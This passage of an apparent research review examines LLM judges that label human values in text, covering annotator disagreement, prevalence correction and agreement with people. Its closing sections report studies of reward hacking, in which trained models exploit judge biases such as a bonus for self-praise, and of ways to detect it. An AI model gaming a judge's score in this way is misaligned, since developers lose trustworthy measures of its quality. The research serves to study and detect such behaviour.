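All five correlations look low, partly because most ratings are 0 and a single point can lift a value past more than a dozen others in the ranking. Suppose two readers both give Universalism: concern a 5. One also gives Humility a 1, the other gives Benevolence: caring a 1, and both rate everything else 0. Their ratings differ by one point on two of the nineteen values, but their rank correlation is 0.5.

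The average size of the differences is easier to interpret. Individuals were 1.11 points from the average of the other raters, and the fine-tuned model was 0.76 points from the average rating. Individuals differed most on Benevolence: caring and Humility (1.62 points each) and least on Security: personal (0.41). The low figure for Security: personal may not show a shared understanding of the value, since most people probably rated it 0 for most posts.

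### Why readers differ

For eight of the nineteen values, how strongly people held the value predicted how highly they rated it in posts. The eight were both kinds of Security, Power and Self-direction, plus Achievement and Stimulation. Neither kind of Conformity showed the effect. If the researchers used the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about one such result in nineteen tests.

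Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their values onto what they read. If so, a classifier trained mainly on labels from people who value security highly would assign the Security label more often than other readers would.

Some participants also explained their ratings. One post was a warning about a strong solar storm. One reader saw care for others in the decision to share the news, while another thought of the northern lights and saw Humility and a love of nature. Guidelines could settle this case if they specified whether labellers should judge the act of posting or the event described.

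Another post was about an American football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One reader focused on the thanks and saw caring and dependability, while another focused on his success and saw Achievement. Both readers can be right, because the post includes both the thanks and the success.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish real differences of interpretation from mistakes and from the effects of a forced choice. Suppose two readers both think Benevolence and Achievement are reasonable labels for the football post, but each must choose one. If they choose at random, they will disagree half the time despite reading the post in the same way. Asking for every reasonable label avoids this.

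Experts in Milkova and Rudnev's study of Russian posts agreed more when they could assign several values to the same post. Kappa averaged 0.49 across the ten values, compared with 0.30 when experts judged one value at a time. For Conformity, it was 0.27 compared with 0.09. Experts asked only about Conformity may disagree on whether to answer yes for a post that fits Conformity but fits Tradition better. But different experts labelled different posts in the two exercises, so the format may explain only part of the difference.

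People also contradict themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Two people who share a view but are each that inconsistent on a yes-or-no question will also disagree with each other about 25% of the time.

### Which values language models confuse

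When language models misidentify a value, they often choose one with a similar motive. In July 2026, *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* reported 21 model runs on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. The models ranked the three most likely values for each text. In the 20 runs with reliable output, the correct value came first in 68.3% of cases and was among the top three in 89.2%.

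A label counted as correct here if two other language models had agreed on it. At least one of two human annotators chose the same value for 95% of the texts, but both did so for only 61%. The researchers had already discarded the candidates on which the two labelling models disagreed, which were about two thirds of those both had labelled. They then kept the highest-scoring examples of each value, so ordinary texts would probably be harder to classify.

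About half of the wrong answers (50.9%) were neighbours of the correct value on Schwartz's circle. The expected share would have been 24.4% if the errors had depended only on how often each model used each label. When the wrong answer was a neighbour, the model ranked the correct value second or third in 87.5% of cases, compared with 47.2% for other errors. The models had usually identified the right part of the circle but ranked the values in the wrong order.

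The table shows the typical misreadings of the 62 texts that at least half the models got wrong in the same way. Steps around the circle follow the order the study lists the values in.

| Correct value | Models' answer | Steps apart | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 1 | Concern for everyone becomes care for particular people |
| Conformity | Security | 1 | The safety that a norm produces replaces the norm |
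| Security | Power | 1 | Protection looks like domination |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 1 | The model notices pleasure and misses novelty |
| Tradition | Conformity | 1 | An inherited practice looks like obedience |
| Achievement | Self-Direction | 3 | The model notices independence and misses the goal |

Models labelled Universalism as Benevolence in 29.5% of cases, but Benevolence as Universalism in only 2.9%. A mostly one-way error suggests that models apply one of the values too narrowly, which a contrast rule might correct. Models confused Stimulation and Hedonism in both directions, with error rates of 18.2% and 14.5%. For such pairs, it may be better to let the judge return both values.

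Confusing two neighbouring values can still distort results for broader categories. Security and Power are next to each other but belong to different broad categories, Conservation and Self-Enhancement. Of all the errors, 55.5% crossed a boundary between broad categories. The models overstated the share of Openness to Change by 4.9 percentage points and understated Conservation by 3.0 points. GPT-4 tended to err in the same directions on Milkova and Rudnev's posts.

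Each model had to put one value first, so permission to give several labels might change the pattern.

### Predicting where readers will disagree

A classifier can be trained to predict what share of readers see a value in a text, as well as whether the value is present. If six out of ten readers see Security in a post, a classifier trained on the majority view should output "yes", and one trained on the full range of answers should output 60%. A classifier trained on the majority view may also give a probability of 60%, but that number reflects uncertainty about what the majority would say.

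*Will Annotators Disagree?* tested two ways to flag disputed arguments in the 2023 competition's data, using eight values and the four annotators whose work overlapped most. An argument counted as disputed for a value if the four annotators did not all give it the same label.

One method for detecting arguments that annotators disagree about predicted each annotator's label and flagged an argument when the predictions differed. It reached an F1 of at most 0.36, below the 0.51 from random guessing. Another method was trained directly on whether people had disagreed about past arguments, and it reached 0.80 with a language model and about 0.70 with a small encoder.

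Predicting each person's label may do so badly because a mistake about any one of the four annotators can create a false disagreement or hide a real one. But the comparison is not entirely fair. The researchers used paraphrased arguments to balance disputed and undisputed cases for the direct method, but could not do this when predicting each person's label.

A developer can use a direct prediction of disagreement to find which texts need more labels, but not to find out who will disagree or why. The model making the prediction is also trained on every past disagreement, including those caused by carelessness.

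### Judging for a particular reader

A personalised judge has the reader as another input:

f(text, definition, reader) → label

The judge needs some information about the reader. Age, gender and politics are easy to collect, but Xu and Jurgens report mixed evidence on whether they help. Members of the same group often label texts differently, and a model that relies on group membership may reproduce stereotypes.

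Epstein and colleagues used people's answers to 25 calibration questions, each of which shows a post and asks how much it reflects a particular value. To choose the questions, they had 51 people rate the same 30 posts for all nineteen values, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in how people's ratings differed. For each of the first 25 patterns, they picked the post and value that showed it most clearly. These patterns explained 86% of the disagreement. Needing 25 patterns for only 51 people suggests that readers do not fall into a few simple types.

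A separate model for each value then combines the reader's 25 answers with the fine-tuned GPT-4o's predictions for the post. These models are random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. For example, GPT-4o might predict a rating of 2 for Benevolence: caring, and the forest might raise it to 4 if the reader's answers resemble those of people who see caring in many posts.

Personalisation increased the correlation with individual ratings from 0.294 to 0.334. The forests learned from ratings of 3,000 posts, compared with 600 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the extra data may explain part of the gain. The forests changed the predictions most for Humility, by an average of 0.77 points. But the calibration questions covered neither Humility nor Security: societal, so the forests can adjust predictions for these values only by using a reader's answers about other values. It is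 unclear how well that would work for readers outside the United States.

*Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025) used a reader's other annotations instead of calibration questions. Five people marked the sentiment, emotions, argument, topic and values in each of 50 comments from a Dutch survey on energy policy. Their agreement on values was close to chance (Fleiss' kappa = 0.014).

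A small language model predicted each reader's values with an average F1 of 0.22 when given only a comment. The average rose to about 0.35 when the prompt included the reader's four other kinds of annotation for that comment and for nine similar comments. Examples of only one kind of annotation did not improve the average. The method requires the reader to have annotated the comment already, so it cannot predict how someone will see a text they haven't read. The study also had only five readers, so its results are weak evidence about people in general.

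### One standard or several legitimate readings

Some researchers treat disagreement mainly as a reason to improve the instructions. Milkova and Rudnev argue that a text may have several plausible interpretations, but that theory-based definitions can narrow them down and prevent spurious labels. In Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech experiment, annotators agreed far more when they had detailed guidelines than when they had a short definition.

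The post about disabilities shows how a definition might help. Schwartz and colleagues define Humility as recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things. A reminder not to judge by appearances is humble in the everyday sense but fits that definition less well. Readers who saw Humility in the post may have been using the word's everyday meaning.

Other researchers, often called perspectivists, think that different labels can reflect equally valid readings. Epstein and colleagues take this view and point out that people in their study disagreed even after training and a gating test. But these people practised on only four posts, which is much less preparation than ValuesML's annotators received, so the study cannot show how much disagreement thorough guidelines would remove. ValuesML's annotators still often chose different labels, which suggests that guidelines cannot remove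 all disagreement.

Both sides can also cite the finding about people's own values as support. A perspectivist can say that someone who cares about security notices threats that others miss. A supporter of a single standard can call the same tendency a bias that training should correct. The finding shows that some disagreement is systematic, but it doesn't show that every reading is legitimate.

If three readers rate a post 6 for Humility and three rate it 0, averaging gives 3, which matches none of their views. Keeping each reader's view separate avoids this but, as Xu and Jurgens note, requires more detailed labels and more computing power. Someone also has to decide whose views to include.

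### Choosing by purpose

A judge needs one standard when its verdict applies to everyone. A forum must either remove a post or leave it up, and its users need to know which rule it applied. A developer testing whether an AI assistant's answers are honest also needs one standard, because a judge that adapted to each reader could pass an exaggerated answer for someone who doesn't mind exaggeration.

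Researchers who compare texts also need a common standard, so that differences in the results come from the texts. Shared guidelines may not be enough. Yeste and Rosso warn that comparisons between languages in the ValuesML collection partly reflect the habits of the teams that labelled the texts.

A majority vote can supply a single answer when experts disagree. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), six experts identified the main values in interviews about people's hopes and worries, and the researchers chose three values per interview by majority vote. This gives a model a clear target, but it is a weaker standard than a written rule because it doesn't show why the majority chose those values.

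Readers' different interpretations of a text matter when the judge is meant to predict how people see it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a language model on 4,503 of Epstein and colleagues' posts and found that it was closer to the average rating than individual people were. Such a judge can describe how a feed looks to a typical reader. But a personalised judge is more suitable when a user asks for more posts that express caring, because the request depends on what that user sees as caring.

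Personalisation also has risks. Epstein and colleagues warn that measuring values in posts could help advertisers target people with persuasive messages, and that ranking posts by value could shut users off from other views.

Predicting where annotators will disagree can help either kind of judge. *Will Annotators Disagree?* suggests that the moderator of a public debate could use these predictions to find arguments that participants may understand differently, then ask the participants what they mean. A developer with one fixed definition of Security could use the same predictions to find texts that the definition doesn't yet settle.

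## Testing a judge and using its verdicts

A judge can be good enough for one use and misleading for another, so the test has to match the use. A forum might delete a post because a judge found a threat in it. A political scientist might count how often a judge finds Security in party manifestos, or compare the counts for two parties. A developer might train an AI model on the judge's verdicts.

| Use | What a test has to show |
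|---|---|
| Acting on the verdict for one text | How often a positive verdict is right when the value is as rare as it is in practice |
| Counting a value in a collection | That false and missed labels cancel out, or how common each kind is |
| Comparing groups of texts | The error rates in each group |
| Training a model | That the judge stays accurate on the responses the model learns to write |

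### Verdicts on a rare value

Suppose that 1% of texts express Humility, and that a judge is right about 95% of the texts that express it and 95% of those that don't. For 10,000 texts, the verdicts would be:

| | Expresses Humility | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says yes | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Judge says no | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 positive verdicts (16%) are correct. The judge also labels 5.9% of the texts as expressing Humility, almost six times the true share. Its negative verdicts are right 99.9% of the time, so it could still reduce the number of texts people need to read from 10,000 to 590.

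If half of the texts expressed Humility, 95% of the same judge's positive verdicts would be correct. Precision measured on a balanced test set, or on a collection like ValuesML, whose texts were chosen because they express values, will therefore be higher than the judge's precision on ordinary texts.

A standard formula can correct the count. Let θ be the true share of texts with the value, q₁ the judge's recall, and q₀ its specificity, the share of texts without the value that it correctly rejects. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the share of positive verdicts, p:

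p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, the corrected share is (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 0.01, which matches the true share. The correction doesn't show which 95 of the 590 positive verdicts are right.

In practice, q₀ and q₁ aren't known exactly, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set, a sample of texts with known labels. When a value is rare, small errors in these estimates can change the corrected share a lot. Estimating specificity at 96% instead of 95% would give a corrected share of 2.1%, twice the true figure, and estimating it at 94% would give a share slightly below zero. An error of one percentage point is typical even with 475 labelled texts that don't express the value.

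The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If recall and specificity are both 55%, the formula divides by 0.10, which multiplies any error in p by ten. The same paper notes that using one calibration set for several AI models assumes the judge has the same error rates on all of them.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges that look for defects in the work of AI agents. In one test the judge reported none, which could mean that there were no defects or that the judge could not detect them. Finding out which requires human labels.

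### Counting values and comparing groups

On the test sentences, Yeste and Rosso's classifier found 39% fewer value mentions than the experts did when it used the default threshold of 0.5, and 28% more when it used a threshold tuned for macro-F1.

They also tried prevalence-matched thresholds. If annotators found Security: societal in 9% of the validation sentences, the threshold for that value is the one at which the classifier also assigns it to 9%. False and missed labels then cancel out in the count. These thresholds brought the total within 1% of the experts' total without changing macro-F1. Thresholds based on only 50 annotated documents typically came within 4.4%.

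This worked partly because the test sentences resembled the validation sentences. Copying each value's share from the validation set, without running a classifier, was almost as accurate. For single languages, where the texts and annotation teams differed more, the classifier's totals were off by 16.5% on average and by up to 45%.

Accurate totals don't guarantee accurate comparisons. Suppose that Humility appears in 1% of one party's texts and 3% of another's. The judge with 95% recall and specificity would report 5.9% and 7.7%. The difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.8, and the second party seems to express Humility 1.3 times as often instead of three times. If the error rates are the same in both groups, then:

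reported difference = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true difference

A less sensitive classifier shrinks differences much more. In Yeste and Rosso's example, a classifier with 50% recall and 95% specificity reduces a difference of 8 points to 3.6.

They tested comparisons between manifestos and news, and between the nine original languages. The table shows the size of the estimated differences relative to those in the expert labels, where a value of 1 is correct. The last column covers the 126 language differences that were statistically significant in the expert labels.

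| Method | Total mentions | Manifesto–news differences | Language differences | Significant language differences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 42% |
| Threshold tuned for macro-F1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 52% |
| Prevalence-matched thresholds | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 49% |
| Average of calibrated probabilities | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 58% |
| Prevalence-matched, with Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.04 | 2.56 | 1.60 | 37% |
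| Calibrated average, corrected for each group | 1.00 | not reported | not reported | 86% |

Calibration adjusts the probabilities so that, for example, about 30% of the sentences given a probability of 0.3 carry the value. Calibration made the total accurate but shrank the differences between groups.

The Rogan–Gladen correction had the opposite effect, because it used the same error rates for every group. The classifier wrongly found Universalism: concern in 8.1% of the manifesto sentences without it, but in only 2.8% of the news sentences without it. Many of these extra errors were therefore counted as real mentions. The corrected difference between manifestos and news was 30.4 points, compared with 10.2 in the experts' labels.

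Prevalence-matched thresholds kept the manifesto–news differences at about the right size because the extra false labels in manifestos happened to offset the usual shrinkage. Yeste and Rosso warn that the two errors may not cancel out in another collection. Even here, the method failed to detect that Security: societal is 6.1 points more common in manifestos.

The most accurate language comparisons came from correcting each language's estimate with its own annotated documents. One version measures the classifier's average error on those documents and adjusts the estimate by that amount. With about 58 annotated documents per language, this version found 86% of the significant differences and cut the average error in a language's total from 16.5% to about 4%. With about 22 documents per language, it found 60% of the differences, compared with 51% for plain counts. With about six, it was less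 accurate than plain counts.

Researchers with fewer documents can use the validation set to measure how much differences shrink, then divide their measured differences by that factor. This correction raised the relative size of the language differences from 0.58 to 0.90, but it also magnified random errors, so the average error across all comparisons rose.

These results measure agreement with the annotators, so a correction that brings the Hebrew counts closer to the Hebrew labels also reproduces the habits of the team that assigned those labels.

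Yeste and Rosso also counted labels from Gemma-2-9B, a small language model. It overcounted value mentions by 61% to 86% when prompted with examples and undercounted them by 54% after training on the labelled data. The experts found Stimulation more often in manifestos than in news, by 4.8 points, but one version of Gemma found it more often in news, by 3.2 points. Each version ran only once, and larger models might do better.

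*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) distinguishes significant differences between groups that have the wrong sign from those that have the right sign but the wrong size. Both can occur when a model's errors depend on the group. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) notes that a study's findings then also depend on which model labelled the texts.

### Agreement with people and with other models

In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the components of language models that affect honesty, harmlessness and four other qualities. They suppressed or strengthened those components and used the language model Qwen3-30B to judge the resulting answers.

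To check this judge, they sampled 50 answers for each quality and added two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One person also labelled the answers for harmlessness and honesty. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

| | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Person and Qwen | 0.875 | 0.619 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 0.875 | 0.640 |
| Person and Gemini | 0.875 | 0.665 |
| Qwen and GPT-5 | 0.864 | 0.440 |
| Qwen and Gemini | 1.000 | 0.619 |
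| GPT-5 and Gemini | 0.864 | 0.880 |

The prompts may explain why agreement was higher on harmlessness. The harmlessness prompt gives a specific test, which is whether the answer avoids responding to a harmful request. The honesty prompt gives no test beyond whether the answer is honest. As printed in the paper, it also includes the answer but not the question, and whether an answer is true can depend on the question. For example, "Nothing much happens" is true of swallowing watermelon seeds but false of swallowing yew seeds, which are poisonous.

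GPT-5 and Gemini agreed with each other about honesty much more than either agreed with the person. If about half of the answers were honest, these kappas would mean that the two models disagreed on about three of the 50 answers, while GPT-5 and the person disagreed on about nine. Both models would then have disagreed with the person on at least six answers. The person may have been wrong about some of them, but we can't tell that from the models' agreement.

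With 50 answers, a kappa of 0.64 has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way. Agreement between people can't be measured with one annotator. No human checked the other four qualities.

Models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the nine models were worth:

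effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli chose many items that divided people, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

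Similar judges can agree almost perfectly without being accurate. *STONIC* (2026) compared several classifiers of Schwartz's values. Two versions of one classifier, one applied to single sentences and the other to whole texts, had a median rank correlation of 0.976. A classifier built on a different model had a correlation of only 0.311 with the sentence version, and these two gave the same top value for 31.3% of texts.

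If a judge is meant to label texts as trained readers would, those readers' labels are the standard, even though people, like models, make shared mistakes. Another model's labels are only a prediction of theirs.

A judge can have low agreement with people because a text or the definition is unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators. In the studies where people were more consistent, models agreed with a person about 89% of the time when two other people had agreed on the text, and about 66% of the time when those two had disagreed. Reporting agreement separately for these two kinds of text helps to distinguish a poor judge from an unclear text or definition.

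A judge can also agree with people more than people agree with each other and still be unreliable on single texts. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, one judge rated the logic of AI responses. Its kappa with people was 0.21, compared with 0.10 between people. But the judge and the people ranked the methods that produced the responses in the same order. That supports using the judge to compare methods, but not to decide whether one response is logical. Similarly, the kappa that Rakshit and colleagues report for ValueJudge doesn't show whether ValueJudge's counts are accurate.

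### Choosing training data by its value labels

Developers often train AI models on preference data, which pairs a chosen response with a rejected one. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used value labels to select such data for 15 values, including honesty, empathy and violence:

1. A small language model listed the values expressed in each response.
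2. For each target value, the researchers kept the pairs in which only one response expressed it.
3. If that was the rejected response, they swapped the two, so that training always favoured the value.
4. They trained eight models on each set of pairs.

They had to swap 55% of the honesty pairs, which meant training in favour of the responses the original raters had liked less.

Three people checked 100 selected responses for each value, choosing from four values or none. A label counted as correct if at least one person chose it. By this lenient standard, precision was 99% for violence, 84% for honesty, 54% for curiosity and 38% for empathy. Arora and colleagues suggest that people expect AI models to be empathetic and mark empathy only when it is unusually strong. If so, the people and the labelling model used different definitions. The check doesn't show whether the other response in each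 pair lacked the value.

The researchers then had the trained models write about political topics, using prompts that also told them to express the target value. Without training or this instruction, Mistral-Instruct expressed the target value in 2.8% of responses on average. This rose to 4.5% with training alone, 42.9% with the instruction alone and 48.8% with both.

Training a model for one value also changed how it expressed others. Models trained for creativity often expressed innovation, and models trained for justice often expressed fairness. Models trained for any of the 15 values showed more empathy and validated the user's feelings or views more. Training for honesty, empathy or legality led models to refuse more harmful requests. Training for violence or deception led them to refuse fewer, and training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence did. Scores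 on tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

All of these side effects appeared in models that received both the training and the instruction. In models already trained to follow instructions, the instruction had a much larger effect on the target value than the training did, so it may also explain much of the change in other values.

The labelling model's errors can affect the trained model through the pairs it selects. Random errors mostly weaken the training, because the wrongly selected responses have little in common. A consistent error gives them a common feature, which the model can learn. For example, if the labelling model saw curiosity in every response that ended with a question, training for curiosity would produce more questions. (The human annotators often confused curiosity with engagement.)

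Arora and colleagues used the same labelling method to measure the results. If that method mistook asking questions for curiosity, it would count the trained models' extra questions as curiosity, and the training would appear to have worked. Researchers could detect this error before training by testing the method on minimal pairs, as they do to find shortcuts, or afterwards by having people label the trained models' responses.

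### Training a model to score well

A judge's errors matter even more in reinforcement learning, where a model writes responses, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the score as:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

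The judge's bias changes which responses training favours only if it adds more to some responses' scores than to others. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias while true quality stays level or falls.

Wang and colleagues added known biases to a judge, such as a bonus for responses that praised themselves, and trained a small model on the judge's scores. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight experiments. On a set of medical questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the added bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

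The model exploited a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses. A model could exploit a Conformity judge's bias toward politeness sooner for the same reason, since polite advice may often respect other people's expectations as well.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested judges that apply a rubric, a written list of criteria for each question. On responses from before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of criteria for medical questions. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met during training, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The test on responses from before training had therefore overstated the judge's reliability.

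With a stronger judge, which had agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges wrongly gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or merely discussed the right topic. A judge of Conformity would make the last of these errors if it gave credit to advice that mentioned a rule without treating it as a reason.

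A better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the responses of the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things to include, and the trained model's responses were more complete but longer and less accurate. A Security checklist that rewarded every warning without penalising false alarms could similarly train a model to fill its advice with unnecessary warnings.

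Developers can look for reward hacking by scoring responses with a second judge throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps, using a stronger model from a different family. A constant gap between the two judges' scores may only mean that one is stricter, but if the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting an error in the training judge. The second judge may share some of the training judge's errors, so people should also label some of the latest responses.

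A judge may measure the wrong thing even when it agrees with people. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas, using the same model to judge which arguments were better. The model chose the argument that people preferred in 78.5% of the pairs it could decide, and in 93.3% of those where people's preference was strongest.

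Training made the model's moral verdicts more consistent. In ambiguous cases, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem slightly more often. Its agreement with people hardly changed on the pairs of arguments it could decide both before and after training, so measuring that agreement again would not have revealed that its moral judgement had got worse.
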